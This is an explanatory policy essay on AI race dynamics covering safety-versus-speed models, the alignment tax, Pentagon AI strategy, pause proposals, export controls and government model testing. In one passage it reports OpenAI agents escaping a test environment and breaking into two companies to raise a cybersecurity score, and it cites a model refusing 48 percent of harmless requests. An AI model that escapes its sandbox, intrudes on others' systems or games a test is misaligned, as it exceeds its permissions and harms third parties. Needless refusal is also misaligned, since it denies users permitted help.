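In these models every state builds as soon as it can. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead lets states wait until they have learned how to make a technology less risky. The choice of the state in second place, the laggard, then depends on enmity and on how far behind it is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is not very capable, it leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is close to the leader, it gambles on cutting corners to gain the advantage. More enmity can make a laggard gamble when it would otherwise have waited, but not the reverse.

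When enmity is high, the shared risk falls if a capable state that is behind catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble. A policy that keeps a hostile rival slightly behind might therefore be more dangerous than one that leaves it far behind or lets it catch up, even though a state in a contest ordinarily prefers any lead to none. Armstrong and colleagues' rule does not account for this, because under it a longer lead is always safer.

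A little evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race of at least five rounds. Safe development moved a player forward one step and unsafe development one and a half, but each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

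Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those facing 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted they would be. In an analysis of 338 people that the researchers had not planned in advance, players' choices depended on how the race was going. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe option nearly doubled after their opponent had done so. Players also tended to choose it more when they were behind, though this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how ready people are to endanger everybody. It does suggest that telling competitors about a larger danger may change their behaviour less than showing them that their rival is being careful.

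Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can lead states to use it more boldly. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon with a 2 percent chance of disaster or a more powerful version with a 20 percent chance, and it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then cut the danger of the powerful version to 8 percent, and the state decides that the advantage is now worth the risk. Each version is at least as safe as before, but the risk the state runs has risen from 2 percent to 8 percent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation and finds that it occurs only when states are not yet using the riskiest versions. Once they are, making those versions safer lowers the risk they run.

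### When safety costs less than the lead

Armstrong and colleagues fix the alignment tax at one unit of capability. If full safety instead lowers capability by *t* units, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *D*/(*te*), again capped at 1. Only the ratio of *D* to *t* matters, so both can be measured in months. A leader that is three months ahead, has an enmity of 1 and would need five months to take all the precautions takes 60 percent of them. If researchers found a way to do the same work in three months, it would take them all.

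Even a government that considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster will therefore adopt full safety measures, as long as they don't use up its lead. Halving the alignment tax has the same effect as halving the enmity between rivals, and engineers can do it without changing how any government thinks.

But when rivals are exactly level, *D* is 0 and the formula gives no safety, however small the tax. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar result for a race between developers who start level and copy whichever strategy does best. When the prize is close and ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do better by being safe if unsafe work has more than a 33 percent chance of ending in a setback, but they settle on unsafe work until that chance passes 78 percent. If ignoring safety makes them only 5 percent faster, they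 still choose unsafe work against their collective interest when the chance of a setback is between about 5 and 68 percent. Even a small advantage can win the whole prize, so it is nearly as tempting as a large one. When the prize is a long way off, the gains from each step matter more and safe developers do much better.

A low alignment tax removes most of the conflict between safety and competitiveness for a state with a comfortable lead. Only a tax of zero or less would do the same for a state that is tied with its rival in a race decided by the smallest advantage.

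### What alignment costs in practice

Researchers usually measure the tax by comparing a model's scores on maths, coding and general knowledge before and after safety training. Early results were discouraging for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training lowered reasoning accuracy on three benchmarks, and that the training data that improved safety more also reduced accuracy more.

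Later methods reduced capability much less. The method in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) kept most losses within 1 percent, and the worst was 2.67 percent. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) changed the training data instead of the training method. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on ordinary safety data raised its safety scores to 98 or 99 percent but made it worse at reasoning. Training on data closer to the model's own way of writing made it about as safe and preserved much more of its reasoning ability.

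*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reported some cases in which the tax was negative. Training changes a model in small steps, and when a step towards safety would make reasoning worse, the method removes the part of the step that does the damage. The table shows the change in average score, in points out of 100, on five tests of general ability for this method and three others, tested on models of three sizes.

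| Safety method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAVeR² | +1.45 | −0.68 | +0.49 |
| TARS | +0.10 | −2.01 | −0.77 |
| STAR-1 | −2.49 | −4.04 | −4.65 |
| Alpha-align | −1.96 | −5.55 | −8.99 |

SAVeR² raised the average safety score of the largest of these models from 66 to 94. On DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, it raised the score for safe reasoning from 38 to 73, while the general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

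The gains in the top row are too small to show that safety training makes models more capable. One of the five tests is a maths contest with 30 questions, so a single extra correct answer adds 0.67 points to the average. With one fewer correct answer, the 14-billion-parameter model's average would have fallen slightly. A safer reading is that the best current methods change scores by about a point in either direction, while a careless choice of method can lower them by nine.

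Test scores also leave out needless refusals, which users would notice. The seven-billion-parameter model in the top row refused 48 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, compared with 5 percent before its safety training. When Sun and colleagues added training against needless refusals, the figure fell to 22 percent, but the model became slightly less safe. These refusals would affect an army more than most customers because so many of its ordinary requests are about weapons and targets.

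The measurements of the alignment tax mostly concern models that refuse to help with harmful requests. Keeping a much more capable model under control is a different problem and may carry a higher tax. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate model safety, notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and recommends testing safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique if its tax is low, and counts the difficulty of implementing it as part of the tax. The paper's own method teaches models good behaviour by adding synthetic text to their early training, with little loss of ability.

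Time may be the largest part of the alignment tax. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, they spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety, take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Requiring each company to spend 25 percent on safety lowers the risk to 54 percent. A shared rule that slows research, so that the race takes 69 months instead of 18, lowers the risk to 4 percent.

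Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as a scenario. If the comparison is even roughly right, the safety measures that require giving up less do less good. A company that slows down alone also achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The signatories promise safety controls and audits but accept no limit on speed, so in the model each still has as much to gain as before from going faster.

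### The Pentagon's ranking of the risks

In his strategy for the Department of War, Hegseth writes under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, take him to mean alignment "between humans and AI", the usual sense in AI policy. But the surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and how quickly the department learns, so he could conceivably have meant agreement among the department's own offices.

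Hegseth's sentence is about AI that the armed forces buy, build and use, though people who quote it sometimes suggest it applies more widely. He was writing to the Pentagon's senior leaders, the heads of its combatant commands and the directors of its agencies. He did not tell AI companies how fast to develop new models or how to test those they sell to the public.

Within the department, however, the ranking applies to almost everything. The seven projects that Hegseth wants to set the pace include AI agents for office work and AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". An office assistant that misreads an instruction wastes a few hours of someone's time, and waiting for a better one could plausibly do more harm. This is much less plausible for a system that helps choose targets. Hegseth makes no distinction between the two, and tells officials to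 approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

He also makes speed much easier to see than safety. Each project must report monthly how quickly it deploys AI, and Air University quotes him as saying that these figures will become the new benchmarks for programmes across the department. The unclassified text contains no requirement to report regularly how often the systems misbehave. Until something goes wrong, an official who fields a project with a fault will look better in the monthly report than one who delays it to fix the fault.

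The race models imply that a state with a lead can take more care over safety, and Hegseth writes that the United States has a lead. His refusal to give up any of it for safety would make sense if the lead were very short, if safety required a great deal of time, money or capability, or if coming second were close to a disaster. He gives no figures for any of these. Measurements of the alignment tax make the expense of safety training an unlikely reason, at least for the kinds of safety that researchers have measured. The time that testing and certification take is a more likely reason, since he lists both among the obstacles to remove. Refusals are another. Within 180 days, the department's contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that a supplier's own policies cannot rule out a lawful military task.

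Arbel and Tokson dispute that coming second would be so bad. They argue that military competition in AI has no finishing line and that the leader's discoveries soon leak out. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same approach and released R1. In the race model, the lack of a finishing line lowers *e*, which leaves more room for safety. Leaks shorten *D*, which leaves less room, but they also mean that a state that skips precautions to get ahead won't stay ahead for long.

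Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that make the most advanced chips as technologies where a lead can last, because the knowledge is hard to copy and the factories are very expensive. They expect AI to spread faster because so much of it is software and ideas. If they are right, taking a few weeks to fix a badly aligned system would usually do the United States little harm. But a temporary lead can still decide a war that starts while it lasts, and Hegseth's commanders have to plan for that.

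## Pauses: why the leader and the follower both refuse, and on what terms they might agree

Alignment work uses up part of a state's lead. A pause can use up all of it, because a lead is a length of time and the rival can keep working while the leader stands still. The state in second place objects that if both stop at once, it stays second for as long as the pause lasts. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, describes both fears. Washington thinks slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing thinks it would put China further behind.

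At least one person in Beijing sees the Soviet Union's experience as a precedent. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that the United States and the Soviet Union needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build up nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

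### What a pause does to the gap

Who loses from a pause depends on the form it takes. The table assumes that the leader starts six months ahead and that the follower keeps up its present pace until the terms require it to stop.

| Terms | What happens to the gap | Who has reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The leader stops alone for three months | It falls to three months | The leader |
| Both stop at once | It stays at six months | A follower that expected to catch up, or a leader that expected to pull away |
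| Both accept a limit that the leader has already reached | It closes in six months | The leader |
| Both accept a limit that neither has reached | It lasts until the leader reaches the limit, then closes in six months | The leader, but with less at stake for now |
| Only the follower slows down | It grows | The follower |

A moratorium on superintelligence belongs in the fourth row. It lets the follower keep catching up and the leader keep its advantage for now, which may be part of its appeal.

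Each state compares a joint stop, however even-handed it looks, with what it expects to happen without one. Suppose the leader expects its lead to grow from six months to nine over the period of the stop, while the follower expects to cut it to three. Each then expects a stop to leave it three months worse off, so both have a reason to refuse, even though their forecasts can't both be right.

Whether they do refuse depends on how much they value the lower risk. Let *w* again be the weight that a state gives to its rival's result, and *b* what the pause is worth to each state in shared safety. Suppose also that each month of lead is worth *m* to the state that gains it and costs its rival the same amount. A state then values the safety at (1 − *w*)*b* and each lost month at (1 + *w*)*m*, so it accepts a pause if it expects to lose fewer months than

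(1 − *w*)*b* / (1 + *w*)*m*

If the safety gained from a pause is worth six months of lead (an invented figure), a state with a *w* of 0 will give up as much as six months of lead for a pause. At 0.5 it will give up at most two months, at 0.8 about three weeks, and at 1 nothing. The two states in the example would therefore agree to pause if both had a *w* of 0 and refuse if both had a *w* of 0.5, even if they thought AI was equally dangerous in both cases.

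### How far ahead the United States is

Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores as of 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

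These estimates compare open models with closed ones. They indicate the American lead only because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. They also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the real lead could be longer. The lead can change quickly too. In written answers published by the US Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that a single Chinese release, DeepSeek's R1, had temporarily cut it from 18 months to 6.

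The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that the Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

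China is only a few months behind in models, which is surprising given how short of chips it is. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes this partly to smuggled chips and the use of American computing power through data centres in other countries. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" (Willison 2026). Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on it, slowing American progress would also slow theirs.

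Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that different countries can lead on benchmarks, in cyber attack, in robotics and in putting AI to use. He argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. This is close to Powell's point about relative gains, and it suggests that the six-month gap in cybersecurity should worry a defence ministry more than the three-month gap on general benchmarks.

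### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) puts the wait at 60 to 90 days.

If all work stopped for that long and China carried on, the American lead would shrink by two to three months. But researchers could keep using the older model during the wait. If the new model would double their research speed, they would do in 90 days with the old model what would take 45 days with the new one, so the wait would set them back 45 days. More generally, if the new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *T* days causes a delay of *T*(1 − 1/*s*) days. The table shows this delay in months for a single wait.

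| Effect of the wait | Delay | What is left of a three-month lead | What is left of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work stops | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Researchers do without a model that would double their speed | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 4.5 to 5 |
| Researchers do without a model that would make them a quarter faster | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.4 to 2.6 | 5.4 to 5.6 |

The leading government could accept one wait in nearly every case. Under the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, this is true even if it considers a Chinese success as bad as a disaster. But each new frontier model would bring another wait. If every model doubled the speed of research, two or three waits would use up a three-month lead, and four to six would use up a six-month lead. Waiting would also use up the most lead when new models speed up research the most, which is when Amodei is most anxious for companies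 to wait.

Distillation would reduce how much of its lead the United States loses by pausing. If half of China's progress came from copying American models, each month of American delay would shrink the lead by only about half a month.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

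A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and by mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatures.

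Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023, he thought, a pause had made little sense because researchers could have learned little about alignment from the weak models of the time. Now they could learn a great deal, and an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

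- Outside evaluators work inside each company with the access of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei said American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". Bauschard calls this the China clause. It makes the length of a slowdown meant to address a shared danger depend on relative capability. Amodei wants a year or two, but public estimates of the lead range from about three to seven months. Unless unreleased American models are much further ahead, most of the extra time has to come from slowing China as well, by agreement or otherwise.

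David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI "czar", replied that companies were free to slow down without asking for anything in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers. But a company that slows down alone falls behind the others, which is why Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Liability gives each company a reason to take care, but it is less effective against harms too large for the company to pay for.

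Sacks also thinks the danger is smaller than Amodei does. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. This objection doesn't depend on China, because a government that believes the risk is low can refuse a pause without caring who is ahead. In the game that Fernández Domingos and Han gave their participants, two players who always chose safe development could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 27 if it was 60 percent. At the lower risk both do better by racing, so neither has anything to gain from a joint pause.

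Others distrusted the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He opposed industry self-regulation. A pause would have held Anthropic's rivals in their current positions, much as it would China, yet Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay, though doing so committed them to nothing.

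The US and Chinese governments were less receptive. Leicht and Singer (2026) write in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that Trump indicated he was not interested. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Leicht thinks companies would need their government to remove legal barriers to coordination, since antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree on a slower pace. They would also need it to bind any company that refused. If one major developer kept going, he says, the risk would be almost as great as before.

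On 30 November Amodei published more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a wait before new models help build their successors, and a slower pace at the frontier. In answer to Sacks, he also wants to keep existing liability in full and add regulation to it, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

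Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, and this period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 14-day wait sets the company back one week. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have minded.

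Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer close to worthless. He compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when he ought to stop. He supposes that Anthropic might need six more generations of its model Claude once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days in total. Fear of China can't explain such a short wait, since 14 days is a small part of even a three-month lead. But a company acting alone must also consider other American companies, which may be much closer behind.

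### Slowing only the rival

A government that sees AI as a contest has good reason to want its rival to slow down. US export controls, for example, restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In the earlier formula, these controls give the rival a negative *g*, so they become more attractive as *w* rises.

Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* attributes the democracies' lead in computing power partly to these controls and urges the democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that computing power would probably decide the competition, and that China's best chips were falling further behind. The small gap between the two countries' models is some evidence against him, unless smuggling and distillation account for it.

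Amodei wants both export controls and a slower pace at home. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. The race models give him some support, since evenly matched rivals have the least room for safety in them. Controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies time to slow down. If controls put China another three months behind every year, those companies could stop work completely for 90 days a year and keep their current lead. But a government doesn't have to use a longer lead for safety. Hegseth, for example, believes the United States is ahead and has still told his department to hurry.

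How much export controls slow China depends on their design. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* distinguishes two designs. A "freeze-in-place" control sets a fixed limit on chip performance, so the gap widens as American chips improve. A "sliding scale" raises the limit as American technology advances, keeping China a certain distance behind. The Biden administration moved to the freeze in October 2022. The Trump administration moved back towards the sliding scale when it let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China, hoping to keep China dependent on American technology.

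The US government went further in January 2026, when it lifted the ban on selling Nvidia's stronger H200 to China, subject to a 25 percent export tax, according to The Washington Times' *Air Force One diplomacy could reopen China*. In May the Commerce Department cleared sales to ten large Chinese technology companies. A security expert quoted in AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* said the decision would help China's computing efforts at the expense of America's. Yet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that spring that no sales had gone through, and blamed Chinese policy. Beijing apparently preferred building up its own chip industry to getting foreign chips faster.

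The administration that showed no interest in slowing American AI was also making it easier for China to speed up. That fits a *w* well below 1, unless the administration expected dependence on Nvidia to hold China back in the long run. Amodei was pushing for tighter controls in November, and Mowshowitz wants Congress to pass three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Amodei tells people who say China makes pacing impossible that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

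### Trading the controls for a pause

The United States could also bargain with its power to slow China's progress. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The United States must therefore, on this argument, be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress, so that China has a reason to accept a deal that slows both countries.

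The threat works by lowering what China expects to achieve without a deal. Suppose again that the gap is six months and that China expects to cut it to three. A joint stop would hold the gap at six, leaving China three months worse off than it expected to be without a deal. If American throttling would instead widen the gap to nine months, the same stop would leave China three months better off than no deal, but only because the alternative has become worse.

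The threat also affects Washington's decision, which is a harder problem for the proposal. The more effective the threat, the less reason a contest-minded government has to trade it away. If throttling would widen the gap to nine months, the United States gives up three months of lead by agreeing to stop at six. In the earlier example, a state with a *w* of 0.5 would be willing to give up only two months, so it would throttle China and reject the deal.

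That changes if throttling also hurts the United States, through lost chip sales and possible Chinese retaliation. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has already withheld shipments of critical minerals and magnets. Such losses could make a deal attractive to Washington, but they also give Beijing reason to doubt that Washington would carry out the threat.

Another objection is that throttling would confirm to China that it is in a contest. Singer thinks Beijing rejected the September calls partly because it fiercely opposes any American attempt to contain its economy, and throttling is plainly containment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and throttling could have the same effect. If throttling raised China's *w* from 0.5 to 0.8, China would give up less than one month for a pause, down from two. Each round of controls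 also encourages China to make its own chips, which weakens the next threat. Rhodium says the Biden-era controls "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance.

Bauschard also raises a military worry, that a very large American lead might make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became lasting.

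These objections apply more to new throttling than to the trade itself. China is already under chip controls, so an offer to lift some of them in return for a joint pause would probably surprise Beijing more than a threat to tighten them. And if China objects to permanent second place, a limit that neither state has reached would partly address that objection, because China could still catch up while staying under the limit.

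Neither side would have to like or trust the other. The Center for American Progress argued in September 2026, before Trump and Xi met, that pacing needed mutual self-interest. It said the United States should raise the idea with China because others might not take it seriously until a government did. Singer expects that China's position could change if its companies start to see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That would raise *b* in the formula.

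### When restraint would last

An agreement also has to hold when a country is tempted to break it. In RAND's repeated game, where each country had to choose one pace permanently, restraint was hard to sustain when AGI was near. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries respond to each other. In this version, both keep to the baseline pace until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

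A country that breaks away now has an advantage for only one round, because its rival accelerates in the next. The advantage pays off only if AGI arrives in that round, whereas the added risk of catastrophe lasts until AGI arrives, whenever that is. Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round, *G* the gain from being the only one accelerating when it does, and *r* the cost of the added risk. If both paces bring the same returns in the meantime, RAND's condition for restraint reduces to

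*aG* < *r*

Take a gain of 2 and a risk of 1. In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries accelerate. With the grim trigger, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving is below 50 percent a round. RAND's countries care only about their own results. Including relative concern *w* multiplies the gain by 1 + *w* and the risk by 1 − *w*, as before, with this effect:

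| *w* | Restraint holds if the chance of AGI in each round is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 6% |
| 1 | never holds |

A round is, in effect, the time a country needs to notice a rival's acceleration and respond. If AGI has a 3 percent chance of arriving each month, a country that cheats unnoticed for a month has a 3 percent chance of succeeding, and over a year the chance rises to 31 percent. So two states with a *w* of 0.5 would keep to a pause if each could catch the other within a month, but not if it took a year. With a *w* of 0, they would keep to it in both cases. States that treat AI as a contest need much faster inspection to sustain the same agreement. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating.

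Restraint is also easier if the slower pace brings larger benefits in the meantime, for instance because more reliable products sell better, and if nobody knows exactly when the race will end. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, neither side has a reason to hold back in that round, since no punishment can follow. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before it either, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round.

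The two countries in RAND's model have the same payoffs and, when they choose the same pace, the same chance of reaching AGI first. This symmetry is the study's main weakness as a guide to the present. Abraham and colleagues suggest unequal payoffs as an extension. They also note that the country that finishes second might gain by learning from the first, which would reduce the reward for winning. Accidents during accelerated development, they add, might turn the public against AI and slow the reckless country down.

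*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe harms every state equally, whichever state causes it. A state deciding whether to deploy its AI now or wait faces that harm either way, so it cancels out of the decision. The catastrophe, however severe, gives the state no reason to wait, and states may deploy even when they expect to end up worse off. The paper calls these conditions the "suicide region".

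The two models differ because they rest on different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In RAND's model, two countries that both hold back avoid the added risk, so the risk counts in favour of holding back. The risk cancels out only if a state expects its rival to run the same risk whatever the state itself does. This reasonably describes a leader deciding whether to wait alone, and it helps explain why warnings about danger have so little effect on governments that expect their rivals to carry on. A pause that both sides could enforce would change that expectation.

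Some strategists would rather not depend on a pause. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The goal is to avoid a strategic disaster regardless of who reaches AGI first.

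## Evaluations: which tests survive competition

A government that refuses to pause AI development might still agree to test models. Testing need not slow anyone down much, because evaluators can examine a model while its developer is still building the product around it. Knowing what a model can do is also useful to a government, even if it never acts on the result. The Trump administration showed no interest in slowing AI down in September 2026, yet it runs a testing centre and has also given its intelligence agencies testing work.

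### Four choices in an evaluation commitment

Anyone who promises to evaluate models has to decide who does the testing, what they look for, who sees the result and what must happen if the result is bad. On each question, a state in a contest can accept some answers fairly easily but will probably resist others.

| | Easier to accept in a contest | Harder to accept |
|---|---|---|
| **Who tests** | The state's own agencies | Foreign governments, or inspectors the state doesn't control |
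| **For what** | Attacks an enemy could carry out with the model; flaws in a rival's models | Whether the state's own models stay under control |
| **Who sees the result** | The developer and officials with security clearance | The public, and therefore the rival |
| **What follows a bad result** | Advice to the developer, early warning for defenders | A delay or a ban |

The relative-gains formula explains most of this. Foreign testers and published results raise *g*, the rival's gain from the information. A duty to act on the result raises *c*, the cost. Tests for misuse have a high private benefit *p*, because an attacker would hit the state's own hospitals and banks. Loss of control looks more like a shared danger, which counts for less as *w* rises. The loss-of-control row is the least certain, though, since an escaped model may well do its first damage at home.

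Adding a duty to a test can even make it less attractive. Take the earlier example of a secret test, which has a private benefit of 1, a shared benefit of 2 and a cost of 1.5. Suppose that a duty to hold back any model that fails would double both the shared benefit and the cost. A state with a *w* of 0 prefers the test with the duty, which it values at 2, to the test without it, which it values at 1.5. Above a *w* of 0.25, it prefers the test without the duty. At 0.5, the test with the duty is worth nothing to the state, but it would still run the test without the duty. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they suggest that a government in a contest may keep a test and drop the duty to hold back models that fail it.

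### From safety to security

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), that the new name reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. It ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

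He seems to have been right about loss of control. The institute later started the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund, and in 2026 it was still warning about the limits of current safety methods.

The American change went further. In November 2023, at President Biden's direction, the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) quotes him as saying that regulators had used national security as a cover, and that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". NIST (2025) described the new centre as industry's main point of contact within the government.

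According to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's name then changed again, from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes the centre's mandate, which closely matches the left-hand column of the table. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It assesses the abilities of American and adversary systems, looks for backdoors in the adversaries' systems, and follows "the state of international SI competition". It also represents the United States abroad, where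 it is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which includes resisting some foreign tests.

The word "demonstrable" also matters. An evaluator can show that today's model helps someone attack a network, but until a model has escaped its developer's control, it is much harder to show that next year's model will.

### Testing the rival's models

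In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested models before release. Since the change of 2025, every model named as the subject of an assessment in NIST's list of posts for the centre has been Chinese. American models appear in these assessments for comparison.

| Date of test or report | Model | Comparison with American models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 and two versions of R1 | The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best of the three |
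| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The best Chinese model up to then, but behind the leading American ones |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Similar to a model released six months earlier, or four months earlier on cyber tasks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Took full control of the target in none of 41 hacking tasks, where the best models managed 20 on average |

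The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows where a figure like "eight months" comes from. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then analysed the results like an exam, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50 percent when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each area equal weight.

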